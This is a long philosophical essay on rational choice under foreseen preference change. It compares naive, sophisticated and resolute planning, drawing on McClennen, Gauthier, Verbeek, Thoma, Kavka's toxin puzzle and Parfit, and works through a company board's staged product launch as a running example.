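Foresight can either encourage or discourage drug use. Hammond's potential addict refuses the drug because refusing once settles the matter. Someone who will have the same chance every day may reason differently. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (2002), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person who would prefer never to be addicted but expects to become addicted whatever they do today, and so decides they might as well start. But someone who knows that using the drug today will make it harder to refuse tomorrow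 also has an extra reason to refuse today. If temptation depends only on past use, sophisticated people are more likely than naive people to develop a harmful addiction, but also more likely to quit one.

If temptation is strongest in youth and later fades, a sophisticated person who expects to lose interest in the drug no longer sees addiction as inevitable, and so has a reason to hold out. Naive people may start when temptation is high and then keep putting off quitting. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider fading temptation the more realistic case, and conclude that self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only in people who are at least partly unaware of them. Sophistication can therefore leave people worse off through unwinding, as it does the filmgoer, but this depends on temptation returning at every step.

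### What buying a lock reveals

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether an agent foresees its own changes. Donaldson and Selden (1981), in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, showed that a consumer's purchases can't confirm or refute a change of tastes unless we first assume a good deal about the consumer's preferences. Willingness to pay for fewer options is more informative. A naive agent expects to follow its plan, so it has no use for a device that limits its later choices, though it might accept a free one out of indifference. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore take the existence of alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs as evidence that people are at least partly sophisticated.

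The most an agent will pay for a lock can also show how likely it thinks a change is. In the staged launch, the board will pay up to 8q, where q is the probability it assigns to a change, but never more than 3, because above 3 it would rather not launch. A board that would pay at most 0.8 must therefore put the chance of a change at one in ten.

Gul and Pesendorfer base their theory on such choices. They consider an agent that can have high consumption in just one of three periods and must first decide which periods to leave open. Suppose it ranks being committed to the third period first, choosing between the second and third next, and choosing among all three last. This ranking implies that it expects to take the high consumption at the first chance. An agent that prefers late consumption but is indifferent among these arrangements must expect to wait.

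The indifferent agent may be right about itself or it may be naive, and only its later behaviour will show which. Gul and Pesendorfer's test is whether removing options the agent would not in fact choose leaves its valuation unchanged. A naive board fails this test because it values an unlocked launch at 3 but would value it at −5 if holding back became impossible, even though it was never going to hold back. A sophisticated board values the launch at −5 in both cases.

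In *Anticipating preference reversals*, Le Yaouanq (2015) extends the idea to agents that are unsure what they will do, and measures how wrong their predictions are. His method would offer the board a device that takes the decision away from the later directors, blocking expansion with probability κ and forcing it otherwise. If those directors would choose not to expand 60% of the time, the device is an improvement whenever κ is above 0.6, and a sophisticated board accepts it in exactly those cases. A naive board refuses some devices that would help it. If it accepts only when κ is above 0.95, it overestimates its future restraint by 35 percentage points.

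Refusing a lock is weaker evidence about whether an agent expects its preferences to change than buying one is. Le Yaouanq points out that people who are unsure what they ought to want later have a good reason to avoid commitment, so an observer could mistake their caution for naivety. But buying a lock does not prove that the agent expects its preferences to change either. On the reading Gul and Pesendorfer favour, the agent ranks outcomes the same way throughout, but temptation is unpleasant and resisting it takes effort. A board might then pay for a lock just to avoid the argument, even if it expected to vote against expansion every time.

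## How does resolute choice work, and what is the argument for it?

A sophisticated board plans only what it expects to do, so its conduct matches its plans. It could also achieve this match by later doing what it planned, which is called resolute choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in his 1990 book, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, describes it as deliberation on two levels. The agent first compares complete plans by their outcomes, including plans it would later be tempted to abandon, and adopts one. At each later choice, it asks which option fits the plan, even if it would now prefer another outcome.

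In the staged launch, a resolute board votes to launch in a limited way and never expand, and it does not buy the lock. A naive board votes for the same plan but later expands, while the resolute board does not expand because it follows its plan.

McClennen's agent keeps to its plan only if events turn out as expected. If the risk proved small enough for today's directors to accept, the later board could expand and still be resolute.

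### The principle a resolute agent gives up

McClennen builds his account from conditions that a rational planner might be expected to meet. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out three of them:

- Dynamic consistency: a plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable at each later choice.
- Coincidence of forms: the agent aims for the same outcome whether it settles everything in one choice or chooses step by step.
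- Separability: at a later point, the agent chooses as it would if a new decision tree began there, with the same options and no history.

An agent can meet all three conditions only if its preferences won't reverse. As Lotito explains, resolute, sophisticated and naive choice differ in which condition they give up.

| | Dynamic consistency | Coincidence of forms | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
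| Naive | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Sophisticated | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps |
| Resolute | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |

If a machine could carry out a board's whole plan after a single vote, at no cost, all three boards would vote to launch and never expand. When the boards have to vote twice, only the sophisticated board changes its plan.

Suppose another company already sells a product in a limited way and has never made a plan about expansion. Its directors count losses once, and they would expand if offered the same gain at the same risk. Separability requires the later board to expand too, because its options are the same. A resolute board holds back because it launched without a lock, relying on a plan instead, and it treats that history as relevant.

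Backward induction depends on separability, which allows an agent to solve the last part of a decision tree without considering how it got there. McClennen argues that an agent who accepts separability can only adjust to its later self, never coordinate with it. He developed his account for agents who evaluate gambles in ways that conflict with expected utility theory, as he explains in the book's chapter *Connections* (1990), but the same reasoning applies to other foreseen reversals of preference.

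### Willpower, sensitivity to the plan, and stubbornness

Calling an agent resolute could mean that it has the willpower to keep a commitment. On this reading, the later directors think expansion is the better choice but make themselves vote against it. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* suggests a similar reading by connecting McClennen's account with the idea of the earlier self as a controlling self. But McClennen sets aside cases in which an outside force, such as a physically addictive drug, overwhelms the will. He is interested in a Ulysses who can still reason but goes wrong by reassessing everything from his standpoint at the time.

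Resolute choice could also mean that the agent's later evaluation is sensitive to its earlier plan. The directors would still expand if they met the choice afresh, but they take the plan as a reason to hold back. They need not struggle with themselves, because the plan has changed their conclusion about what to do. This reading fits McClennen's rejection of separability best. He distinguishes such an agent from one that simply likes keeping its plans and so prefers holding back for its own sake. McClennen's agent cares about results and follows plans because doing so gets better results.

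Resolute choice also differs from mere stubbornness. A stubborn board would refuse to expand even after tests showed that the risk was acceptable by its original standards. It would also keep to a plan that made both the earlier and later boards worse off. McClennen admits that an agent could use resolve to tyrannise its later selves, but he defends only resolve that works as cooperation between earlier and later selves.

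Updateless choice also judges later acts from an earlier standpoint. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving any information. Suppose someone who can predict the agent's behaviour tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he pays the agent $10,000, but only if he predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. A resolute agent pays on tails if it adopted this policy before the toss. If it first hears of the offer after the coin has landed tails, it has no plan to keep. An updateless agent pays even then, because it would have chosen the policy beforehand. McClennen comes close to this idea in a footnote, quoted in Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, that leaves open whether an agent should also consider what it would have resolved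 had it thought about the matter earlier. An updateless agent whose preferences will change must still settle which preferences to use when it ranks policies.

### When both selves gain

The later self has a reason to cooperate only if it benefits from the plan. McClennen therefore requires what he calls intrapersonal optimality. In general form, this is the mutual-benefit condition, under which both the earlier and the later self must prefer the plan to what would have happened without it. In *Resolute Choice in interaction*, Lotito describes the arrangement as a bargain between selves.

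Piper gives the example of Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. She could ask her dentist to wire her jaw shut. Her preferences before and during the diet are as follows, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

| | Stick to the diet | Have her jaw wired shut | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene before the diet | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene during the diet | 3 | 1 | 5 |

During the diet, Irene most wants to abandon it. But if she had expected to abandon it, she would have gone to the dentist to have her jaw wired, and she would now have 1 instead of 3. Both the earlier and the later Irene therefore do better if she sticks to the diet than if she has her jaw wired.

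The staged launch has the same structure. The resolute board gets 3, which both boards prefer to the 2 that a sophisticated board gets with the lock and to the 0 it gets if no lock exists. The later board would get 7 if the earlier one had been naive, but the condition compares the plan with what a board that foresees the change would do without it. That board would have bought the lock or declined, so the later board would never have had the chance to expand.

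More than one plan can meet the condition. Suppose the company can expand by any fraction f of the full amount, scaling the gain and the possible loss in proportion. An unlocked launch is then worth 3 − 8f to today's board and 3 + 4f to the later one. Any expansion of less than one eighth is better for both than the lock. With a tenth of the full expansion, today's board gets 2.2 and the later board gets 3.4. Today's board would prefer no expansion, while the later board would prefer as much as possible. Lotito finds the same difficulty in sequential games where two outcomes are better for everyone than the one sophisticated choice produces. She suggests that a theory of bargaining might be needed to choose between them.

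### The pragmatic argument

McClennen's case for resolute choice has four premises and a conclusion:

1. We should judge a way of deliberating by how well it serves the agent's preferences about outcomes.
2. In some cases, a sophisticated agent gets an outcome that both its earlier and later selves like less than the one a resolute agent gets.
3. In those cases, only the sophisticated agent's own commitment to separability keeps it from the better outcome.
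4. The agent can give up that commitment.
5. So in those cases it is rational to deliberate resolutely, and separability is not a requirement of rationality.

Critics of naive choice already judge ways of deliberating by their results when they point out that a trader can offer a naive agent a series of deals, each attractive at the time, that together guarantee a loss. McClennen applies the same standard to sophisticated agents. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), another chapter of his book, describes an entrepreneur who offers to carry out the agent's plan for a modest fee. The sophisticated agent accepts, although carrying out the plan itself would have left it better off however events turned out.

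The board's lock is a fee of this kind. McClennen adds that precommitment also costs freedom and flexibility.

Defenders of separability say that it is not just a habit an agent could drop. One of their arguments is that only present preferences can cause present actions, so a plan made last year cannot move the directors now. McClennen accepts that a past plan cannot directly cause a present action, but replies that the directors can have a present reason to follow it. An agent that follows such plans can coordinate with itself over time and do without locks.

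Another defence of separability is that consistency requires an agent facing the same options to make the same choice. McClennen thinks intuition cannot settle this, since decades of debate have shown that many people have the opposite intuition. He also thinks defenders of separability cannot appeal to results, because in these cases the agent who accepts separability does worse.

Critics also object, as McClennen puts it, that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, so anyone who tries to be resolute will end up behaving naively. He answers that decision theorists expect a naive agent to become sophisticated once it understands what it loses by being naive. He argues that a sophisticated agent should likewise be able to become resolute once it understands what it loses by being sophisticated.

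An agent can become sophisticated just by forecasting its choices better, and it can still do what it most prefers each time. To become resolute, however, it must sometimes turn down an option it would prefer if it faced the choice afresh.

The thresholds are the same for a board unsure of its resolve as for one unsure whether it will change. If a lock is available, the board should proceed without it only if the later directors are more than 7/8 likely to keep to the plan. If no lock exists, it should proceed only if they are more than 5/8 likely to do so. McClennen accepts that an agent's doubts about its capacity for rational choice weaken the case for resolve, but he still concludes that advice about consistent planning and precommitment is really for people who are not fully rational.

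### Gauthier's test

David Gauthier defends a similar view by considering assurances that people give each other. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better by harvesting the two crops together than by working alone. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once he has had his neighbour's help, he will gain nothing by returning it. The neighbour can see this and refuses to help, so they both harvest alone.

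The first farmer could get the help by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return it. But he can't sincerely give that assurance if he believes he will have sufficient reason not to return the help. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how the agent's life goes, including the actions it makes possible as well as the ones it selects. A way of deliberating that leads the farmer to return the help also allows him to give the assurance.

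This reasoning needs a limit, or it would require people to keep foolish promises. Gauthier imagines someone who promises to meet a friend tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for an important interview. He considers releasing people from any assurance that it was irrational to give, but finds this too generous. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for an object they should have known they could get for $50. If the buyer could take the object and refuse to pay because the offer was irrational, sellers would have no reason to trust such offers.

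Under Gauthier's test, an agent should carry out an assurance only if it expects to end up better off than if it had given none. So the buyer should pay if the object is worth the price, even though a lower offer would have been better, and the person with the interview should break the promise.

We can apply the same test to plans. The later directors should compare the 3 they get by holding back with the 2 or 0 they would have had if the board had never adopted the plan, not with the 7 they could get by expanding.

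Under this test, the directors can sometimes abandon their plan. Suppose there was no lock, and the limited launch turns out to be worth −1 instead of 3. The company would have done better to decline, so the plan has proved foolish and the directors need not keep to it.

Gauthier excludes cases in which the agent's values have changed, so applying his test to the board goes beyond his own use of it. The test is applied retrospectively, at the moment of action, so it uses the later board's preferences. The mutual-benefit condition also requires the plan to be better by the earlier board's preferences.

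### From doing better to being rational

Even if resolute agents do better, it may not follow that they are rational. Verbeek rejects what he calls pragmatic foundationalism, the view that success is necessary and sufficient to show that a way of choosing is rational. He attributes this view to McClennen and Gauthier.

Choices involving chance provide simple counterexamples. Suppose an agent can have $1 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, and cares only about the average payoff. It should take the gamble, which is worth $10 on average, even though it will probably get nothing. Likewise, winning a lottery does not make buying the ticket rational. A pragmatist can answer that only expected success matters, so Verbeek concentrates on choices over time that do not involve chance.

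Even there, an agent can do better by accident. Lotito draws on a result by the economist Grout, who proved that in decision trees with at least three choices, naive agents can reach an outcome that every self prefers to the one sophisticated agents reach. For example, suppose someone can stop a project on Monday (outcome d), Tuesday (c) or Wednesday (b), or finish it (a). On Monday and Wednesday they rank the outcomes b, a, d, c from best to worst. On Tuesday they rank them a, c, b, d.

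A sophisticated person foresees that they would stop on Wednesday and get b. On Tuesday they would prefer c to b, so they would stop then instead. Foreseeing this too, they stop on Monday and get d. A naive person continues on Monday hoping for b, continues on Tuesday hoping for a, and stops on Wednesday with b. The person prefers b to d on all three days, so the naive person does better, but they do so by mispredicting their own behaviour. Doing better is therefore not enough to make a way of deliberating rational. A resolute person has a stronger claim to being rational, because they reach the better outcome by carrying out a plan to reach it.

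Verbeek also considers an objection by the philosopher David Velleman, who argues that if we pick a way of choosing because it brings success, we are already relying on a standard of rational choice, which is what we were trying to justify. Verbeek does not think this settles the matter, because a pragmatist will reply that there is no further question once we know what brings success.

He puts more weight on a comparison with belief. A belief can be rational but false, because even good methods of inquiry sometimes fail. He argues that a plan can likewise be rational but unsuccessful. Gauthier rejects the comparison because people sometimes know that their lives would go better if they held a badly supported belief, but nobody can know, at the time of acting, that their life would go better if they acted against methods aimed at making it go well.

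Verbeek replies that this compares the wrong things, because true beliefs are to belief what a good life is to action. Someone who realises that a belief is true has evidence for it, and any plausible method of inquiry would take that evidence into account, so the parallel holds. He concludes that an agent must have good reason to expect success from its way of planning, but that actual success does not show which way of planning is rational.

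He supports this with three cases, each favouring a different way of planning. In the first, an agent wants to minimise its greatest possible regret. It can take lottery B now, or wait and choose between lotteries A and C. The prize depends on which of three events occurs, and the agent has no idea how likely each is.

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret with A, B and C available | Greatest regret with only A and C available |
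|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

Verbeek bases his case for resolute choice on the nature of regret, which is the gap between the prize the agent gets and the best prize it could have had in the same event. A is the best choice while lotteries A, B and C are all available, but once B is gone, C looks better. The agent's preferences between pairs of lotteries are cyclic, so they don't identify a best outcome. Verbeek thinks the agent should be resolute and take A, because someone who cares about regret should still count the option they gave up.

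The second is the potential addict, who Verbeek thinks should be sophisticated and refuse the drug. The third is a boy who dislikes girls, expects to change his mind, and could prevent this by going to an all-male military school. Verbeek thinks he should not try to prevent it and should let his values change.

These cases count against any claim that resolute choice is always best, but Verbeek himself notes that McClennen thinks it superior only where the earlier and later selves can agree on what is best. In the staged launch, the boards agree that 3 is better than 2 or 0, but not that it is best, since the later board values expansion at 7.

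The pragmatic argument therefore gives today's board a good reason to want successors who will keep to its plan, but it is less clear that it gives those successors a sufficient reason to do so. By the time they meet, the company has already launched without paying for the lock, and it will keep that saving even if they expand. Derek Parfit argues in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a volume of essays for Gauthier, that acting on a disposition is not always rational, even if acquiring it was.

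## Can it be rational to act against what one now prefers?

When the later directors meet, they prefer to expand, and the company has already saved the price of the lock. To hold back, they must either act against that preference or come to prefer restraint. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson see a problem for resolute choice either way.

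Suppose the directors prefer expansion, all things considered. To prefer an option is to judge it more choice-worthy, so Steele and Stefánsson think that choosing the other one would "defy the very notion of preference". If the directors instead care about honouring their earlier commitment, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and expanding becomes "expanding and going back on our plan". Directors who hold back for this reason are doing what they most prefer. An earlier board that predicted this and launched without a lock made a sophisticated choice.

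### Does resolve defy preference?

Whether anyone can act against a preference depends on what a preference is. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, discusses Jon Elster's definition, on which an agent prefers x to y if and only if it chooses x when offered both. By this definition nobody can act against a preference, but it doesn't imply anything about what an agent ought to do. Steele and Stefánsson instead treat preferences as judgments, which a person can fail to act on. The dispute is then over whether acting against a preference can be rational.

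Verbeek turns Ulysses into an office worker who must walk past his favourite bar, the Sirens, on his way home to dinner with Penelope. He knows that when his friends call out to him, he will think the bar is the better option, but he also suspects that his judgment outside the bar will be poor. He can then think that the bar looks better and that he shouldn't trust this impression. If he walks on, he acts against his comparison of the two evenings but follows his conclusion about what to do. The charge of incoherence therefore holds only if "prefer" means "conclude, after considering the plan and everything else, that this is what to do". A defender of resolve can agree that nobody should act against a preference in that sense.

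Steele and Stefánsson suggest that defenders may instead have in mind a different kind of decision tree, in which the agent is not really free to choose at the later "choice points". Scott Shapiro holds such a view, on which a genuine decision to go home removes the option of entering the bar. Verbeek objects that we would blame a Ulysses who decided to go home and then drank all night. On Shapiro's account, he can't have genuinely decided, so there is no broken decision to blame him for. The account also implies that genuinely deciding would always prevent weakness of will.

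### Does a resolute agent just value keeping its word?

The later board values expansion at 7 and holding back at 3. If it also attached a value of more than 4 to keeping its plan, it would simply prefer to hold back. Some agents are surely like this, but it is risky to assume that every resolute agent is. Steele and Stefánsson themselves warn, in discussing attitudes to risk, that a theorist can excuse any violation of expected utility theory by redescribing the outcomes. If keeping a plan always proves the agent valued keeping it, the claim that rational agents never act against their preferences rules nothing out.

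McClennen's resolute agent differs from an agent that enjoys keeping plans, which would have a reason to make extra plans just to keep them.

An agent may also stick to a plan because of something else it values. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, imagines Joe, who is committed to his health but expects to want cake in the cafeteria. A sophisticated Joe drinks a litre of water beforehand to dull the craving, which is uncomfortable. A resolute Joe skips the water and takes fruit instead of cake for the sake of his health, which he cares about throughout. DesRoches holds that Joe's value commitment gives him reasons that a passing preference does not, because it is stable and he approves of it on reflection.

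But Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. The economists Infante and colleagues, whom DesRoches answers, ask why Joe's regret about the cake when he looks in the mirror should take priority over his desire for it at the counter.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have this intention. Once you have been paid, you are free to change your mind about drinking the toxin and keep the money.

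| | Drink the toxin | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to drink it | $1 million and a day of illness | $1 million |
| You did not intend to drink it | A day of illness | Nothing |

By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and either way you will be better off not drinking the toxin. You can see this tonight, so you expect not to drink it. But if you plan not to drink it, you don't intend to drink it, and the scanner will detect no intention.

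The contract forbids the obvious ways to make yourself intend to drink the toxin. You may not hire a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, sign away your assets to your least favourite political party, or have a hypnotist implant the intention. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. Kavka concludes that we cannot intend whatever we like, any more than we can believe whatever we like, because our intentions depend on our reasons for the intended act, as our beliefs depend on evidence.

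Kavka mentions in passing people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. They could win the money, because drinking would matter to them for its own sake. They are the agents Steele and Stefánsson describe, who value keeping their word. Someone without this pride can't acquire it by midnight just to win the money.

Gauthier and McClennen think that a rational person could also win without it, and should then drink the toxin. Gauthier compares the whole courses of action open to a person. Nobody can choose tonight both to intend sincerely to drink the toxin and to leave it, just as his farmer cannot choose both to give a sincere assurance and to break it. The remaining options are to win $1 million and be ill for a day, or to win nothing. McClennen's approach reaches the same conclusion, since even in the afternoon the person would rather be ill and rich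 than never have won.

An objector might say that the reason for drinking is strong tonight and weak tomorrow. Gauthier replies to a similar objection about assurances that the reason must still be strong enough when the person acts, or they could not sincerely commit in advance.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, identifies and rejects the principle behind this answer. The principle is that if it is rational to intend to do something in the circumstances one expects, then it is rational to do it when those circumstances arise, whatever one then prefers. The intention is rational because the billionaire pays for it, but he does not pay for drinking the toxin. A defender may reply that the intention served the person's overall interest, but by the afternoon not drinking serves that interest better, because the money is safe and drinking only adds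 pain.

Many philosophers take this as a refutation of Gauthier and McClennen. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both of their answers. By Gauthier's test, a winner should drink even a toxin that caused a month of illness, as long as the million was worth more to them than avoiding the illness. Parfit (2001) imagines a man who has made himself ignore threats, a disposition that once saved his life. Now someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. If he has gained more from the disposition than he will now lose by it, Gauthier's view implies that he should keep the coconut and die. Parfit allows that such a view has some appeal for promises.

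The toxin puzzle is a weaker objection to restraint in the staged launch. Nobody in Kavka's story ever wants the toxin to be drunk, and the money is a reward for the intention alone. In the launch, today's board wants the restraint itself. Someone can therefore refuse the toxin and still think the directors should hold back, but they need a better reason than that it was good to have the intention.

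### Leaving the question closed

Holton answers that a resolute person does not weigh the options again. He accepts that temptation often changes people's judgments as well as their desires. Someone who has resolved to give up smoking, but reconsiders at a party, may well conclude that one cigarette would be best. If they then refuse it, they are acting against their present judgment. On Holton's account, the resolution has to work earlier, by stopping them from reconsidering. They can remind themselves of the resolution and their reasons for it without asking whether it was right.

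Holton defends this as a habit, though it may look like wilful blindness. He argues that people do better if they tend not to reconsider a resolution when they feel the inclination it was meant to overcome, but do tend to reconsider it when circumstances have changed so that it no longer serves its purpose.

Verbeek reaches a similar position from Michael Bratman's theory of planning. People settle some questions in advance because they have little time to deliberate and they make mistakes at the last minute. This helps only if they leave those questions settled until they learn something new. A change of preference they foresaw is not new information, because they took it into account when they made the plan.

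One objection to this is that people could then create reasons out of nothing. Ulysses could have no sufficient reason to pass the bar, and then give himself one merely by deciding to pass it. John Broome replies that a decision doesn't create a reason. It requires Ulysses either to go home or to revoke the decision, without favouring one over the other.

Verbeek thinks a decision can itself create a reason to act. He imagines a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails. When it lands tails, fairness favours Jane, but only because of what the mother decided. The example shows that her decision created a reason, but she had no preference between the children, so it doesn't show whether such a reason can outweigh a preference.

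Govert den Hartogh's comparison with a doctor is closer to the case of Ulysses. A patient follows the doctor's orders because the doctor is better placed to judge, and Ulysses can defer to his earlier decision for the same reason. Verbeek accepts this account for Ulysses, but not for every decision. On this account, the earlier decision loses its authority if the later self can judge at least as well as the earlier one.

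### Which preferences set the standard?

In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Johanna Thoma (2017) asks what standard we use when we say that resolve serves an agent better. In her example, an agent on a coffee break can watch one episode of a television series, two episodes or none. At the start, the agent prefers one episode to none, and none to two. After watching one, she prefers two to one, and one to none. If she is sophisticated, she watches nothing, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none.

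Suppose, as most rational choice theorists do, that an agent's choices should be judged by her preferences at the time. Gauthier would have her ask which way of deliberating best serves those preferences. In his farmers example, the answer stays the same because each farmer wants the same things throughout, but in the coffee break example it changes with the agent's preferences. After the first episode, the best way of deliberating is one that lets her watch the second.

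Gauthier later pointed out that even a tempted person usually wants to resist the same temptation tomorrow. Thoma replies that such a person would most prefer a policy of resisting every day except today.

She thinks McClennen's idea of cooperation between selves does no better. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. She compares the later self to a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked. The farmer may owe his neighbour thanks, but he isn't irrational if he doesn't return the favour. If the selves are one agent, that agent has changed its mind, and the old terms no longer bind it. Sticking to them would be as odd as a farmer insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wanted help.

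Perhaps preferences are only an imperfect guide to what an agent cares about. If the viewer still wants to get her work done, and the second episode only makes this harder for her to see, she should stop after the first. But then she should stop because stopping serves her real aims, and the arguments about deliberation and cooperation add nothing. An agent's later preference may also be the better guide to what she cares about. Thoma cites Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who resolves to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour.

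Thoma finds one case in which it still matters how an agent deliberates. The agent's deeper aims may allow several equally acceptable rankings of her options. If she drifts from one ranking to another, she can end up with something that is worse on all of them, such as a break with no television. This gives her a reason to pick one ranking and stay with it.

### Permission in place of resolve

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman developed a different answer by considering Quinn's example of the man with the pain device, who always prefers to go one setting higher but dreads the top setting. Quinn thought most of us are like this man. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one more bite of food gives us pleasure and makes no visible difference to our weight, but very many bites make a visible difference.

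Tenenbaum and Raffman say that the man has a vague end, a life without serious pain. No single setting makes the difference between achieving it and failing. He must stop somewhere to achieve it, but not at any particular setting. So over a wide range of settings he is permitted to stop, even though he would prefer the next one, and he is also permitted to continue. He would make a mistake if he continued so often that he ended up in agony.

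This allows a person to act against a momentary preference without relying on a resolution. If the man had planned to stop at setting 15, he could go on to 16 without being irrational, provided he stopped in good time. Whether he has acted rationally depends on the whole series of choices, not on any one step. The permission holds only while he still has the end, because if he no longer minded pain, he would have no reason to stop.

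### Wise choice

Włodek Rabinowicz thinks sophisticated and resolute choice are compatible. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), he calls the combination "wise choice". His Swedish article from the same year, *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, gives an example of what wise choice could add.

An agent has an 11% chance of winning a draw. If it wins, it must choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, it prefers to gamble if it wins, because it prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But if it wins, it will then prefer the certain $1 million. These preferences violate independence, the axiom of expected utility theory that an outcome common to two gambles should not affect the choice between them.

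A sophisticated agent will pay a small fee before the draw to remove the option of a certain million, as it would pay McClennen's entrepreneur. It can reply to critics that it has nothing to regret, because it would never have carried out the plan without the fee.

A wise agent also asks how far its preferences will adapt to a plan. If adopting the plan will make it prefer the gamble when the time comes, it can save the fee. If not, it should pay the fee. The agent therefore gives up separability, because its earlier plan can affect its later preferences. It also gives up coincidence of forms, because it may still be unable to carry out some plans.

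A wise agent that keeps its plan is doing what it prefers at the time, so Steele and Stefánsson could hardly call it incoherent. They might describe it as a sophisticated agent that has come to value its plan, and an observer might be unable to tell the two apart. But if an agent's preferences have failed to adapt to its plan, wise choice gives it no reason to keep the plan.

### Rationality at a moment

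Brian Hedden rejects the search for such a reason. In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), he argues that what it is rational for someone to believe or do depends only on their state of mind at the time. Their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should affect them only as their beliefs about another person's attitudes would. Part of his argument is that in some imagined cases, such as a person who splits in two, it is unclear who is the same person as whom. He thinks we can say what each person ought to believe without settling that question.

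A plan made yesterday then has no authority of its own. It can still be evidence about what to do, because if I thought carefully yesterday, I may have noticed something I would miss today. Following it can also save the effort of thinking again. But if I have allowed for all this and still prefer to do something else, I should do it. I may also limit my options today to guard against what I expect to want tomorrow, as I might protect myself against another person.

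McClennen's complaint that sophisticated agents end up worse off is much weaker on this view. Hedden compares these agents to two people in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is best for themselves and together do badly. No self can choose the whole series of actions, so no self is at fault for the result. If Ulysses was rational when he chose to be tied to the mast, no further standard of rationality applies to his voyage as a whole.

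The drawback of judging rationality moment by moment is that someone who takes up a new project every week and finishes none does not count as irrational, if each change suits them at the time. *Resolution and Resolve* objects to this approach on the grounds that philosophers who use it have adopted assumptions from economics without examining them.

### What the later directors should do

Suppose the company has launched without a lock and the later directors are now considering expansion. The chance of loss is still 2%, and they have learned nothing new.

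| Position | Advice to the later directors |
|---|---|
| Steele and Stefánsson | Expand, unless keeping to the plan is worth more than 4 to you. |
| Gauthier and McClennen | Hold back, because the plan has brought you 3 instead of 2 or 0. |
| Holton | Leave the question closed if the plan was meant to resist this very inclination. |
| Verbeek | Hold back if you have reason to distrust your present judgment. |
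| Thoma | Hold back if expansion conflicts with what you really care about, and otherwise expand. |
| Tenenbaum and Raffman | You may hold back if you still aim to keep the company out of serious danger, but you need not do so at this particular step. |
| Rabinowicz | Do what you prefer, now that the plan has had whatever effect it will have on your preferences. |
| Hedden | Expand, once you have considered the plan as evidence. |

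Holton's and Verbeek's advice suits directors who are tired, rushed or overexcited by a possible gain. The directors in the example are none of these: they count losses once at a calm meeting and will still count them once next year. Unless they have some other reason to think the earlier board judged risk better, its decision has no more authority than their own.

Thoma's special case may fit the later directors better. Careful people disagree about how heavily to weigh a possible loss, and the company's aims may not settle whether to count it once or three times. If both weightings are acceptable, a board that expects to switch between them will either pay for the lock or give up the launch, and it will be worse off by both weightings. The later directors can then hold back without going against the company's aims. If they have come to think that counting losses three times was a mistake,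 they no longer have this reason to hold back.

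## Does the argument for resolve survive a lasting change of values?

Once Ulysses is past the Sirens, he can be glad that he did not stay. The directors in the staged launch, by contrast, will still think a year after expanding that they were right to expand. Irene's diet, Joe's cake and Holton's cigarette all involve temptations that pass, so an argument for resolve based on them may not apply to an agent whose values change permanently.

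### The young Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

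Parfit contrasts this with a promise never to give someone cigarettes, even if they beg. A friend can keep that promise because addiction clouds judgment, and Parfit says the same of Odysseus at the mast. But most of us think that people whose judgment is clear can release others from any promise made to them, whatever its wording. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The Russian's wife can refuse her clear-headed husband only if she believes that, in some sense, she made her promise to someone else, a young man who no longer exists.

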